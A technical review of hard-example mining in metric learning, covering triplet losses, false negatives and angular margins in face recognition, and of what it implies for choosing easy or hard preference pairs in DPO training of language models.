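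To fix this, Wu and colleagues draw negatives evenly across the range of distances and cap how often the very closest ones appear. They tested this method on photos of products for sale online. The table gives recall at 1, the percentage of test photos whose nearest neighbour shows the same product. The last row uses their own margin loss, which compares each pair's distance with a learned threshold.

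| Loss | Random negatives | Semi-hard | Even across distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triplet, squared distance | – | 49.7 | 53.4 |
| Triplet, plain distance | – | 47.4 | 54.5 |
| Margin loss | 37.5 | 61.0 | 61.7 |

For the margin loss, replacing random negatives with semi-hard ones gained 23.5 points, and spreading the negatives evenly across distances added only 0.7 more. With semi-hard negatives, plain distance did slightly worse than squared distance, but semi-hard selection already excludes most of the cases where plain distance should help.

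Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020), in *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful*, studied the geometry of collapse in more detail. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they coincide. Their main analysis used the logistic loss with margin P − N, where P is the anchor's similarity to the positive and N is its similarity to the negative.

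Gradient descent moves the negative in the direction opposite to the anchor's vector. If the two nearly coincide, this movement points almost directly towards the centre of the sphere, and rescaling the embedding to length 1 undoes most of it. At an angle of 60 degrees, 87% of the movement runs along the sphere's surface, compared with only 9% at 5 degrees. This is the same weak push that Wu and colleagues describe, because on a sphere of radius 1 the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine.

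Xuan and colleagues call the second cause entanglement. Training changes the network's weights, not the embeddings themselves, and a change in the weights moves similar images in similar ways. Pulling the anchor towards the positive therefore drags a nearby negative along with it. In their simple model, the total change in N is

ΔN + p · P · N · ΔP,

where ΔN and ΔP are the changes without entanglement and p is its strength. Suppose P = 0.6 and N = 0.95, and the positive and the negative lie in perpendicular directions from the anchor. A small step of size β then raises P by 1.28β and lowers N by 0.20β. With p = 1, the second term adds 0.73β to N, so the negative moves closer to the anchor overall.

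Their repair drops the pull when the negative is more similar to the anchor than the positive is, because the pull would do harm there. The loss is then N, and training only pushes the negative away. Otherwise the loss is unchanged. The push on a negative that nearly coincides with the anchor is still weak, but no pull now works against it.

In Xuan and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training on the hardest negatives collapsed on data sets where many triplets were hard at the start, such as photos of birds, cars and hotel rooms. The repaired loss trained successfully on them. Compared with semi-hard training, it raised recall at 1 from 18.8% to 29.2% on hotel rooms, where many triplets stayed hard throughout, and from 67.9% to 73.4% on cars. The gain was at most one percentage point on birds, clothes and products. Avoiding hard negatives can therefore keep a model from learning distinctions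 it is able to learn.

### Wrong labels among the hardest negatives

Another reason Schroff and colleagues did not search the whole training set for hard examples was that they expected mislabelled and badly photographed faces to dominate the selection. If one of Anna's photos is labelled "Ben", for example, it is likely to be the closest picture of "someone else" to each of her other photos.

A few wrong labels can have a large effect. In the data set of 1,000 people with ten photos each, suppose that 1% of the photos have the wrong name and that the network already places photos of the same person close together. For about 10% of anchors, the hardest negative then shows the same person as the anchor, compared with only about one in 50,000 random negatives. Repairing the gradient makes this problem worse, because training then does push Anna's photos apart.

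### Why batch-hard mining worked

*In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification* (Hermans, Beyer and Leibe, 2017) reported good results from training on hard examples. The task was to recognise the same person in images from different cameras. Each batch contained four images of each of 32 people. For every anchor, the paper's batch-hard rule picked the farthest positive and the closest negative within the batch.

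They compared this with using random triplets, using every triplet in the batch, and offline mining, which searches a large part of the training data for hard triplets. The table gives mean average precision on people who were not in the training data. This score is 100 when all images of the right person come first in the search results. The soft margin in the last column replaces the hinge with the logistic loss.

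| Selection | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Soft margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random triplets | 40.8 | 41.7 | 43.5 | 43.6 | 48.4 |
| Offline hard mining | 16.6 | 61.4 | 32.0 | 41.5 | 46.6 |
| All triplets in the batch | 59.4 | 60.5 | 60.3 | 62.1 | 61.0 |
| Batch-hard | 65.1 | 65.3 | 65.1 | 63.8 | 65.8 |

Offline mining did well at one target margin but got stuck at margins of 0.1 and 0.5, while batch-hard mining worked at every setting. Including easy triplets in the average also lowered the score. A batch of 128 images contains 47,616 triplets, many with zero loss. When Hermans and colleagues trained on all triplets at α = 0.2, averaging only over those with a positive loss raised the score from 60.5 to 64.3.

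The small batch seems to matter most. The closest of 124 negatives is harder than a typical one, but the full training set contains many that are closer. Hermans and colleagues therefore call their triplets moderate and compare hard mining in a small batch to moderate mining in a large one. *Joint Discriminative and Metric Embedding Learning for Person Re-Identification* (2022) gives the same explanation. A small batch also excludes most false negatives. In the example with 1% wrong names, a mislabelled photo and a correctly labelled one of the same person rarely land in the same batch, so the share of anchors with a false hardest negative falls from about 10% to about 0.1%. The small batch helps less with the hardest positive, which is a photo of the wrong person for about 4% of anchors, compared with 10% in the full data set.

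The soft margin added only half a point to the best batch-hard score and did not fix offline mining. Hermans and colleagues also used plain rather than squared distances and did not scale their embeddings to length 1, so a close negative still produced a full-strength gradient. In early trials, they noticed that squared distances led to collapse more often, but they did not compare the two side by side.

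Xuan and colleagues also saw collapse with batches of 128, so small batches can't be the whole explanation. Their network had learned from general photographs, so at the start it gave all bird images nearly the same direction. Their similarity measure weakens the push separating images when their directions are that close. Neither paper varies these factors one at a time.

The network's capacity also mattered. Hermans and colleagues describe a phase early in training when all the embeddings crowd together and must move past each other to reach their own clusters. Their normal network got through this phase quickly, but a very small one stayed in it for a long time. Except when they used offline mining, they saw training get stuck only with networks that were too weak. Batch-hard mining remains in use, for example in *Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification from Temporal Sequences with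 Transformer and Hungarian Optimization* (2026).

### When varied classes collapse

A network can keep different classes apart and still map every example of a class to the same point. In *Rethinking preventing class-collapsing in metric learning with margin-based losses*, Levi, Xiao and colleagues (2020) prove that when some labels are wrong, collapsing each class in this way minimizes the triplet loss.

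When the anchor and positive come from class A and the negative from class B, correct labels give zero loss whenever the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is by at least α. The items of class A can therefore lie at various distances from each other. If there are only two classes and 10% of labels are wrong, the three items form the correct triplet 73% of the time and a triplet with the positive and negative swapped 9% of the time. The expected loss is then lowest when the negative is farther by exactly α, as with the hinge loss when annotators disagree. For this to hold with every positive, all the items of class A must be equally far from each other. In 128 dimensions, at most 129 points can be equally far apart at a nonzero distance, so a larger class has to collapse to a point.

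Such a collapse is harmless if the labels capture everything that matters, but it discards any finer structure. Levi and colleagues trained a network on handwritten characters labelled only by alphabet. They then tested it on new alphabets by checking how often a character's nearest neighbour was the same letter. The triplet loss with semi-hard selection scored 49.4%. The score rose to 68.4% when they used only the closest item of the same class in the batch as the positive, a rule from *Improved Embeddings with Easy Positive Triplet Mining* (2019). The gain was much smaller on cars (76.1% to 78.3%) and birds (61.5% to 61.8%).

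This rule uses the closest positive, like the target neighbours of large margin nearest neighbour, but picks it again in every batch. Batch-hard mining instead uses the farthest positive, which makes more sense for recognising people, where front and back views of one person should match. On the training alphabets, using the closest positive lowered accuracy on the alphabet labels from 99.9% to 94.5% but raised it on the letters from 70.3% to 77.5%.

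### False negatives in text retrieval

Modern search systems use the same kind of training. A network embeds a query and a collection of passages, and training pulls the relevant passage towards the query and pushes other passages away. Developers usually find hard negatives by running the query through an existing search model and taking highly ranked passages that are not labelled relevant. But annotators check only a small part of a collection, so some of these passages do answer the query. *ARHN* (2026) describes such false negatives as a persistent source of noise.

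In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on a collection of 1.6 million query-passage pairs. Leaving out 8 of its 15 data sets cut the training set by more than half and improved search results on a standard benchmark by 1.0 point. They also used language models to find false negatives and relabelled these as positives. Without adding any data, this modestly raised the scores of two retrieval models, by 0.7 to 1.4 points on the same benchmark and by 1.7 to 1.8 points on a second one.

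Setting a similarity cut-off is a remedy that takes less work. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) keeps the negatives most similar to the query, provided their similarity is below 95% of the positive's. If the positive scores 0.80, a negative has to score below 0.76. This is close to the semi-hard rule, but its purpose is to avoid wrong labels. A separate model computes the similarities, so the cut-off doesn't depend on how far training has progressed. The cut-off also removes real negatives that are very similar to the positive, such as a passage about the right event in the wrong year.

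Judging each passage separately can avoid this loss. *WebFAQ 2.0* (2026) cites work in which language models judging relevance removed false negatives more effectively than score cut-offs did. *KoVRE* (2026) lists related methods, including one that hides negatives a second model scores above the positive and others that keep all the negatives but weight them by difficulty. In *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (2026), GPT-5 instead writes new negatives that share the query's topic and wording but are irrelevant or contradict the right answer.

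Some false negatives come from how developers build the data. *MoganColBERT-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish retrieval model whose training pairs match a document's title with one of its passages. A second passage from the same document ranks near the top for that title, but it counts as a negative in training. Skipping the first few search results doesn't reliably remove it.

### A claim to test on preference pairs

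For preference training, this history suggests that the most useful examples are correctly labeled ones that the model can learn but still gets wrong or only narrowly right. Experiments could disprove each part of this claim. If it is true, removing pairs already far past the target margin should reduce accuracy only slightly. Adding harder pairs should help a large model more than a small one. Checking the labels of badly misranked pairs should improve the model more than checking the same number of random pairs.

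The part of the claim about what a model is able to learn has the weakest support, since it rests mainly on Hermans and colleagues' observations of networks that got stuck. It is also the hardest part to test. If "able to learn" only means that the model eventually learned the pair, no result could contradict the claim. A fair test needs a measure of learnability chosen in advance, such as whether a slightly larger model trained on other data ranks the pair correctly.

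## Do hard preference pairs help or harm language models?

Researchers call a preference pair "hard" in at least three senses. Its explicit margin may be small, meaning that the two responses get nearly equal ratings or nearly equal scores from a separate reward model. Its implicit margin may be small or negative, meaning that the policy in training barely separates the responses or ranks them in the wrong order. Or it may have a high held-out loss, meaning that similar models misrank it after training on other pairs. Held-out loss is DPO's usual log(1 + exp(−u)), where u is the implicit margin under a model trained without the pair.

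A preference pair can be hard for a model even when its two responses differ greatly in quality. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a pair whose prompt asks for 62,944,725 + 438,869,736,559,012. The chosen response is right and the rejected one is too small by a factor of about ten, so the difference in quality is large. But such sums are difficult for Mistral-7B, a small open model, and the pair has a higher held-out loss than about 60% of the pairs in its data set.

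*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak correlation between explicit and implicit margins on UltraFeedback. Some pairs with a high implicit margin had a strongly negative explicit one. Implicit margins from two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, agreed closely, so related models seem to rank pairs similarly, but differently from the reward model. Gao and colleagues also found that explicit margins from a reward model or GPT-4 barely predict held-out loss.

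*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, divides selection methods into those that keep pairs with a clear preference and those that look for pairs where the policy is uncertain. Many pairs can satisfy both criteria because the margins are only weakly related, though the survey presents these as different approaches.

### Dropping the pairs that trained models get wrong

Gao and colleagues first checked that difficulty is a stable property. They trained four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters ten times each, on different subsets of UltraFeedback. For each of 300 test pairs, they recorded the step after which the implicit margin stayed above 0.4. The models learned the pairs in much the same order every time. Ranking the pairs by held-out loss gives nearly the same order, with a correlation of about 0.93, and takes far less compute.

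Selective DPO splits the training data into two random halves, trains a model on each half and measures its loss on the other. It does this for three random splits, training six models in total, and averages the three held-out losses for each pair. It then trains the actual policy on the pairs with the lowest average loss, from easy to hard.

Gao and colleagues tested four language models (Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B) on UltraFeedback and on a smaller, cleaner set of about 7,000 pairs from Argilla. Including the hard pairs lowered performance for every model on both datasets. The easy pairs worked about as well in random order, so most of the benefit came from leaving the hard pairs out.

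The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions, after training on UltraFeedback. Selective DPO used the easier half of the pairs. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Method | Mistral-7B, length-controlled | Mistral-7B, raw | Llama-3-8B, length-controlled | Llama-3-8B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 18.2% | 15.5% |
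| DPO, labels corrected by a reward model | 15.4% | 13.1% | 19.1% | 15.9% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 20.8% | 22.0% | 20.3% |
| Selective DPO | 27.1% | 28.9% | 24.9% | 25.3% |

The headline gain of 9 to 16 points over DPO is in raw win rate. With length control it is 7 to 12 points, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer responses. They also chose to keep half the data after seeing results on the same 805 instructions, though with a different judge, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

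Dropping hard pairs can also make a model worse at some tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Mistral-7B scored 30% after DPO and 14% after Selective DPO, which kept 50% of the pairs. Some of the lost points were right answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs brought the score back to 29%. Gemma-2-9B lost less than a point.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later reported less favourable results for Selective DPO. It tested the method in five settings, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Selective DPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO in two settings and a lower one in three. On Llama-3-8B, the raw win rate rose from 17% to 30% while the length-controlled rate fell slightly, which suggests that longer answers produced most of the gain. On an instruction-tuned version of that model, Selective DPO scored 3% and DPO scored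 20%, which looks more like a failed run than a measure of the method's ability.

### Too difficult, or badly labelled?

Gao and colleagues conclude that hard pairs do harm because they exceed the model's capacity. To rule out wrong labels as the cause, they flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs, and performance still dropped when training reached those pairs.

But flipping a whole group helps only if more than half of its labels are wrong. If 30% are wrong, flipping corrects those and spoils the other 70%. Yet 30% of the hardest 40% is 12% of the whole data set, which could be nearly every wrong label in it. The experiment shows that the hard pairs are not mostly mislabelled, but it doesn't show that wrong labels cause little of the harm. The second row of the table is better evidence, since a reward model was used to choose which labels to flip. The gains were below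 one point, but this correction could only be as good as the reward model.

Flipping the label also can't fix a pair on which people disagree. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A and a model predicts exactly that. The held-out loss is −log 0.6 = 0.51 if the pair's only label favours A, and −log 0.4 = 0.92 if it favours B. Under a model with perfectly accurate probabilities, a loss above log 2, or 0.69, means the label goes against the majority. The labels on the hardest pairs for such a model would all be minority choices or mistakes, even though no pair exceeded the model's capacity.

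The paper's hardest examples fit this explanation. In one of the three hardest Argilla pairs, the prompt asks for punctuation in a short text about a ferry trip. The rejected response supplies it, while the chosen one adds a long description of the Alaskan coast. In another, the chosen response is effusive and the rejected one is a correct "Yes". Such pairs contradict the rest of the data, including the three easiest pairs, where a plain answer is preferred to one full of giggles and stage directions. Gao and colleagues say that the most difficult examples are likely to be mislabelled, and that those near the model's limit, such as the long addition, have correct labels but need skills the model lacks.

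Their best evidence that capacity matters comes from varying model size. With Qwen-2.5 models on the Argilla pairs, performance peaked when training used the easiest 64% of the data for 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. All three models trained on the same labels, so wrong labels alone can't explain the rise. Either the larger models learn from correct pairs that the smaller ones can't use, or wrong labels harm them less. The peaks come from curves fitted to ten runs per size on one small data set, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

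A 7-billion-parameter model also did slightly worse when a 3-billion-parameter model ranked its training pairs than when a model of its own size did. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that the value of a pair depends on the model, the training settings and the objective as well as the data, and criticises other selection methods for considering only the data.

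### Clear to the reward model, unclear to the policy

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, noticed that earlier work recommended both large explicit margins and small implicit ones, and that these rules often disagreed about the same pair. At the optimum of preference-based reinforcement learning, the policy's implicit margin equals the reward margin. The distance between the two therefore measures how much the policy still has to learn:

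disagreement = explicit margin − implicit margin.

Huang and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, always training on the pair with the largest gap takes less than half as many steps as picking pairs at random. The proof assumes that each response has its own adjustable score and that the preference probabilities are exact.

With a real reward model, the largest disagreements include its mistakes. In one pair, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the policy favoured the right answer by 5.5. The disagreement is 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the average, so a rule based on disagreement would put this pair near the top. Huang and colleagues instead use a measure they call alignment potential:

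alignment potential = |explicit margin| − |implicit margin|.

The table compares their noisy pair with three invented ones.

| Pair | Explicit margin | Implicit margin | Disagreement | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, already learned | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clear, not yet learned | 6.0 | 0.3 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Nearly equal responses | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Noisy pair | 6.2 | −5.5 | 11.7 | 0.7 |

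GPT-4 agreed with the reward model's labels much more often on the top tenth of pairs by alignment potential than on the top tenth by disagreement. But a pair gets the same low score of 0.7 when the reward model is right and the policy is badly mistaken, so selecting by alignment potential leaves out the policy's most confident errors along with the reward model's.

Selecting pairs by alignment potential is close to semi-hard mining, which uses negatives that the model already ranks correctly but not by the full target margin. Both rules skip examples that the model ranks correctly by a wide margin and those it gets badly wrong. Alignment potential can also select pairs that the model ranks slightly wrong, because an implicit margin of −0.3 counts the same as one of 0.3. Unlike semi-hard mining, it also requires a large explicit margin, which is some evidence that the label is right.

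DPO's implicit margins are all zero before training, so Huang and colleagues measured the policy's margin with SimPO's score, which needs no reference policy. They selected 40% of the pairs, about 24,000, by alignment potential and trained on them with SimPO. Compared with training on a random 40%, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for Llama-3-8B and 6.2 points for Gemma-2-9B. Selecting by either margin alone also helped, but less.

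The advantage was less consistent when the models generated new training data. Huang and colleagues added either 10,000 new pairs with high alignment potential or 10,000 ordinary pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts. Length-controlled win rates were 8.0 points higher with the high-potential pairs for Llama trained with SimPO, but only 0.2 to 1.3 points higher in the other three combinations of model and loss.

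Deng and colleagues appear to recommend the opposite, since they choose pairs for which both margins are large. They convert each margin to a probability that the label is right and combine the two as

P = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)).

If both sources give 80%, the result is 94%. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, the result is 50%, so a pair like the noisy one ranks low. Across Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback gave win rates on AlpacaEval 2 that were 3 to 8 points higher than training on all of it.

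The two recommendations are compatible because the implicit margins come from different models. Huang and colleagues measure the margin under the policy before preference training. Deng and colleagues measure it under a small model trained on a random sample of the pairs. For pairs outside that sample, a large margin under the small model is equivalent to a low held-out loss. A pair can therefore meet both criteria if its margin is small under the policy before preference training and large under the small trained model. Such a pair is probably one that the policy can learn but hasn't yet learned.

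### The case for hard pairs

*HPS* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) argues for concentrating on the hardest rejected responses, mainly out of concern about harmful answers. When a prompt has several ranked responses, a loss that fits the whole ranking teaches the model to prefer a mildly harmful answer to a very harmful one. Hard Preference Sampling instead compares only the best response with the others. It picks a rejected response with probability proportional to exp(reward), so if three rejected responses have rewards of 3, 1 and 0 and are otherwise equally likely, it picks them 84%, 11% and 4% of the time.

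Zou and colleagues cite Schroff and colleagues' work on faces as support for using hard examples, although that work avoided the very hardest negatives. Very hard negatives are risky here too, because a rejected response that scores close to the best one is more likely to have been labelled as rejected by mistake. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, Zou and colleagues' method widened the average reward margin by 89% compared with DPO and other methods, and by 83% when they transferred the trained models to a separate safety data set. The rewards themselves, and the similarity of the model's text to reference answers, were only comparable to those of other methods. Zou and colleagues interpret a wider margin as fewer harmful responses, but their loss is designed to widen the margin, and a wider margin doesn't by itself show that the model writes fewer harmful responses.

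Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) challenge Selective DPO more directly in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They computed implicit margins with a Llama model already trained on preferences and kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins, which are roughly the pairs that Selective DPO drops. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on four data sets. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

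| Data set | All pairs | Random 10% | Selective DPO, 10% | Lowest implicit margins, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 19.6% | 17.5% | 20.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 18.6% | 18.1% | 19.9% |

The hard pairs beat a random tenth of the data on every data set, but only by about one point. The comparison with Selective DPO is less informative because Gao and colleagues recommend keeping half of UltraFeedback and a larger share of the Argilla data. They warn that keeping too little leaves only the simplest pairs.

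Qi and colleagues justify their rule by the size of the push from each pair. They note that the push is largest at a margin of zero if no margins are negative, but their rule puts the most negative margins first. They also calculate the push for the model that selects the pairs. The policy they then train starts with a margin of zero on every pair, so at first every pair pushes it equally.

If the selecting model ranked responses accurately, most labels in the lowest tenth of the margins would be wrong, and training on those pairs should do worse than training on random pairs. Training on them did slightly better, so many of the labels were probably right and the selecting model wrong. This is plausible because the implicit reward models that Razin and colleagues trained misranked about a third of new UltraFeedback pairs. A low implicit margin can come from a wrong label or from an error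 by the selecting model, and the results of training on such pairs depend on which is more common.

Qi and colleagues also trained reward models with 2 billion parameters. On RewardBench, a collection of test pairs, models trained on the hard tenth were 1.3 to 4.0 points more accurate than models trained on a random tenth, though training on all the pairs did better on three of the four data sets. But on reasoning pairs, training on the hard tenth of Skywork gave 61% accuracy, compared with 63% for a random tenth and 84% for the full set.

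Watching how a margin changes during training could help to separate the two kinds of misranked pair. Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *RMO*, remove a pair if its margin is negative at the start and falls further after training on the whole data set. Such a pair contradicts what the model learned from the others, whereas a pair whose margin rises may just need more training. Ru and colleagues say that they then discard many of the pairs whose margins stay small. But their formula for the chance of keeping a pair is

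½[1 − tanh((x − τ)/γ)],

where x is the size of the margin after training. For a positive scale γ, this chance falls as x grows, so the formula as printed keeps small margins and discards large ones. The method improved length-controlled win rates by 3.4 points on average, but it also mixes large and small margins within each batch and adds a term to the loss, so the overall gain can't settle whether small margins are useful.

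### How large must the difference in quality be?

Pang and colleagues tested explicit margins by dividing UltraFeedback into three groups according to the difference in rating between the two responses, then training Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. Win rates rose with the rating difference, as one would expect if labels are more often wrong or arbitrary when the ratings are close.

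MixDPO runs DPO on all but the 7,387 pairs with the smallest differences, then trains the model to imitate the chosen responses from those pairs. On Llama-3-8B, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 9.4% to 14.4%, though MixDPO did worse than DPO on another benchmark, Arena-Hard. Because imitation uses only the chosen responses, the result suggests that they are good examples to copy, but it is little evidence of whether the preference between them and the rejected ones is informative.

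*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports the converse, that a comparison can be useful even when the chosen response is not good enough to copy. In its experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model trained with DPO on pairs whose chosen responses came from much smaller models. With chosen responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score was 0.4 points higher than with Tülu 3's own preference data, which uses responses from much stronger models. Chosen responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the score on GSM8K by 5.5 points, even though that model is worse at GSM8K than the model being trained. DPO learns from the difference between the two responses, much as a ranking support vector machine learns from difference vectors, so both responses can be mediocre.

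Hard prompts are different from hard pairs, because a hard prompt can still produce two responses of very different quality. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) compared DPO on the hardest quarter of prompts with DPO on random samples of equal size from the rest, using models based on Tülu and Mistral. The models improved less with the hardest prompts, but this doesn't show that small margins were responsible.

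*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) also varied the explicit margin, in a larger experiment. It studied Direct Nash Optimization, which in practice is a repeated form of DPO, on Llama 3.1 8B. In each of three rounds, the current model writes several responses to a prompt, and GPT-4o adds one of its own and rates them all from 0 to 6. The method then pairs a highly rated response with one rated lower by at least a set number of points, which the experiment varied from 1 to 5. The win rates are against GPT-4o and are length-controlled.

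| Minimum difference in rating | Pairs | Average rating of rejected responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

The strictest filter removed almost 99% of the pairs, but the win rate stayed within a 2.4-point range. The untrained model scored 31.7% under the same evaluation protocol. Lowering the minimum from 2 to 1 added about 93,000 pairs, most of them presumably with a small difference, and had no clear effect.

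Stricter filters also meant less training. At a batch size of 32, one pass takes about 4,600 updates with the loosest filter and 57 with the strictest, so the benefit of more training could hide any harm from small margins. The share of pairs in which GPT-4o's response won also varied, from 30% to 38%. Each filter setting had only one run, and no run was unfiltered. Still, the sweep shows that a small number of clear pairs can produce most of the improvement in this setting.

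### How well did triplets predict these results?

Research on metric learning suggested that the best examples are correctly labelled ones that the model can learn but hasn't yet learned. This predicted Huang and colleagues' finding that picking the largest disagreements also picks errors. It also fits the Qwen experiment, in which larger models benefited from harder pairs.

Selective DPO and Deng and colleagues' method train good policies on easy pairs alone, although in metric learning a network learns nothing from easy triplets. The apparent conflict comes from two meanings of "easy". A triplet is easy when it already meets its target under the network being trained. Selective DPO calls a pair easy when another, trained model ranks it correctly, so the policy still has to learn it. The counterpart of an easy triplet is a pair with a large margin under the current policy, and Huang and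 colleagues get better results by avoiding such pairs.

Selecting examples by difficulty made less difference in preference training than in metric learning. In Wu and colleagues' experiment on product photos, semi-hard negatives beat random ones by more than 23 points, because the random ones were nearly all too easy. Preference training doesn't have that problem. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, training on a random tenth of the pairs gave an average win rate of 18.1%, compared with 18.3% for all the pairs and 19.2% for the selected tenth. When hard pairs did harm, they usually lowered the win rate, and none of the preference studies reports anything like the collapse of a face-recognition network.

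We don't yet know whether capacity or labelling explains most of that harm, but an experiment could separate them. Experimenters would have several people relabel the pairs that a 3-billion-parameter model fails on after training, and keep only the pairs on which those people agree. If these pairs still harm the small model but help one with 14 billion parameters, capacity is the better explanation. If they help both models, the original labels caused most of the harm.

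## Does it help to set the margin by hand or adapt it to each example?

Changing the target margin gives finer control over the influence of hard pairs than leaving them out of training. The margin can be changed for all examples at once or for each one separately. Researchers have tried both in face recognition, where the size of a margin has a clear meaning.

Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, trained a network to classify photos by person. Besides an embedding for each photo, the network learns a vector for each person that serves as the centre of their photos. All these vectors have length 1, so only the angle between a photo and a centre affects the score. If θ is the photo's angle to the right person's centre and θⱼ its angle to another person's, the loss is

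−log [exp(s·cos(θ + m)) / (exp(s·cos(θ + m)) + Σ exp(s·cos θⱼ))].

The scale s is 64 and the margin m is 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. Suppose a photo lies 40 degrees from the right centre and 65 degrees from the nearest wrong one. Without the margin, the two scores are 49 and 27, and the photo has almost no effect on training. Adding the margin to the first angle lowers the right person's score to 23, so the photo counts as misclassified until it comes within about 36 degrees of the right centre.

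The network can't meet this target by making its scores larger, because every vector ends on a sphere of radius 1, and 0.5 radians is the same distance everywhere on its surface. The sphere also limits how large a target can be. If the target is a difference between two cosines, it can't exceed 2. Nguyen, Nguyen and Tiulpin (2022), in *AdaTriplet*, used this kind of target in a triplet loss to train networks to match X-rays of the same patient, and accuracy already dropped significantly when the target was above 0.5.

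The table gives the accuracy of Deng, Guo and colleagues' networks at deciding whether two photos show the same person.

| Loss | General photos | Front and side views | Different ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin, free lengths | 99.08% | 94.39% | 92.33% |
| No margin, fixed lengths | 98.56% | 89.79% | 88.72% |
| ArcFace, m = 0.4 | 99.53% | 95.41% | 94.98% |
| ArcFace, m = 0.5 | 99.53% | 95.56% | 95.15% |
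| ArcFace, m = 0.55 | 99.41% | 95.32% | 95.05% |

Adding a margin made a large difference once the lengths were fixed, but its exact size hardly mattered between 0.4 and 0.55.

### Margins that follow image quality or training progress

Some surveillance photos are too blurred for anyone to identify the person in them. A network can fit them only by learning irrelevant clues, such as the colour of the clothes. It keeps getting them wrong, so they are always among its hard examples. *AdaFace* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2022) therefore makes the margin depend on image quality.

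An angular margin m multiplies a photo's gradient by sin(θ + m)/sin θ. As θ increases and the photo gets harder, this factor shrinks if m is positive and grows if m is negative. AdaFace therefore sets m to 0.4 for the poorest photos and −0.4 for the clearest. It also subtracts a constant from the cosine that is larger for clear photos. When the network gives the right person almost no probability, a photo at θ = 120° has a factor of 0.70 if it is poor and 1.15 if it is clear. At 60° the factors are swapped. AdaFace estimates quality from the length of the embedding before the network rescales it. This length had a correlation of 0.52 with a standard quality score.

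On the low-quality TinyFace images, AdaFace's first match was right for 68.2% of photos, compared with 63.7% for CurricularFace, an earlier adaptive loss. The two methods did equally well on high-quality photos. AdaFace's gain seems to depend on the training photos. Both methods scored 41.0 on low-quality surveillance tests after training on the original photos. When Kim, Jain and Liu randomly cropped, blurred or recoloured some of the training photos, AdaFace rose to 41.8 and CurricularFace fell to 40.8. In this comparison, AdaFace's way of adapting the margin helped only when training included more photos that were hard because information was missing.

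A target can also change over time. In *Maintaining Difficulty*, Tomchak, Marques and colleagues (2026) started a triplet loss with a target of zero and raised it by 0.01 after each pass through the data in which more than 95% of triplets met the current target. The table gives recall at 1, averaged over three runs.

| Images | Constant 0.3 | Steady rise to 1 | Rise only when 95% are easy |
|---|---|---|---|
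| Faces (LFW) | 27.3 | 36.4 | 39.5 |
| Celebrity faces | 13.7 | 10.1 | 21.7 |
| Birds | 27.0 | 33.4 | 37.9 |
| Cars | 32.9 | 43.2 | 43.9 |

These gains are large, but the comparison includes only one constant, 0.3. On celebrity faces, the adaptive target levelled off near 0.5, and a constant of 0.5 might have done as well. Nguyen and colleagues compared an adaptive target with a small search over constants on knee X-rays. Their method sets the target from the average lead during training. With a plain triplet loss, it ranked the right patient first 93.7% of the time, and the best constant reached 93.6%. Adapting the target saved some searching but didn't improve on a well-chosen constant.

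### What a target means when scores have no fixed scale

A reward model's scores have no upper limit, unlike angles on a sphere, so scaling them up is enough to meet any fixed margin on the pairs the model already ranks correctly.

For a support vector machine, the size of the target is entirely redundant. Replace the usual target of 1 with γ, so that training minimises

½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, γ − u).

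Writing w = γv and b = γa turns this into

γ² · [½‖v‖² + (C/γ) · Σ max(0, 1 − u′)],

where u′ is the margin under v and a. Doubling the target therefore gives the same boundary as halving C, with all the scores doubled.

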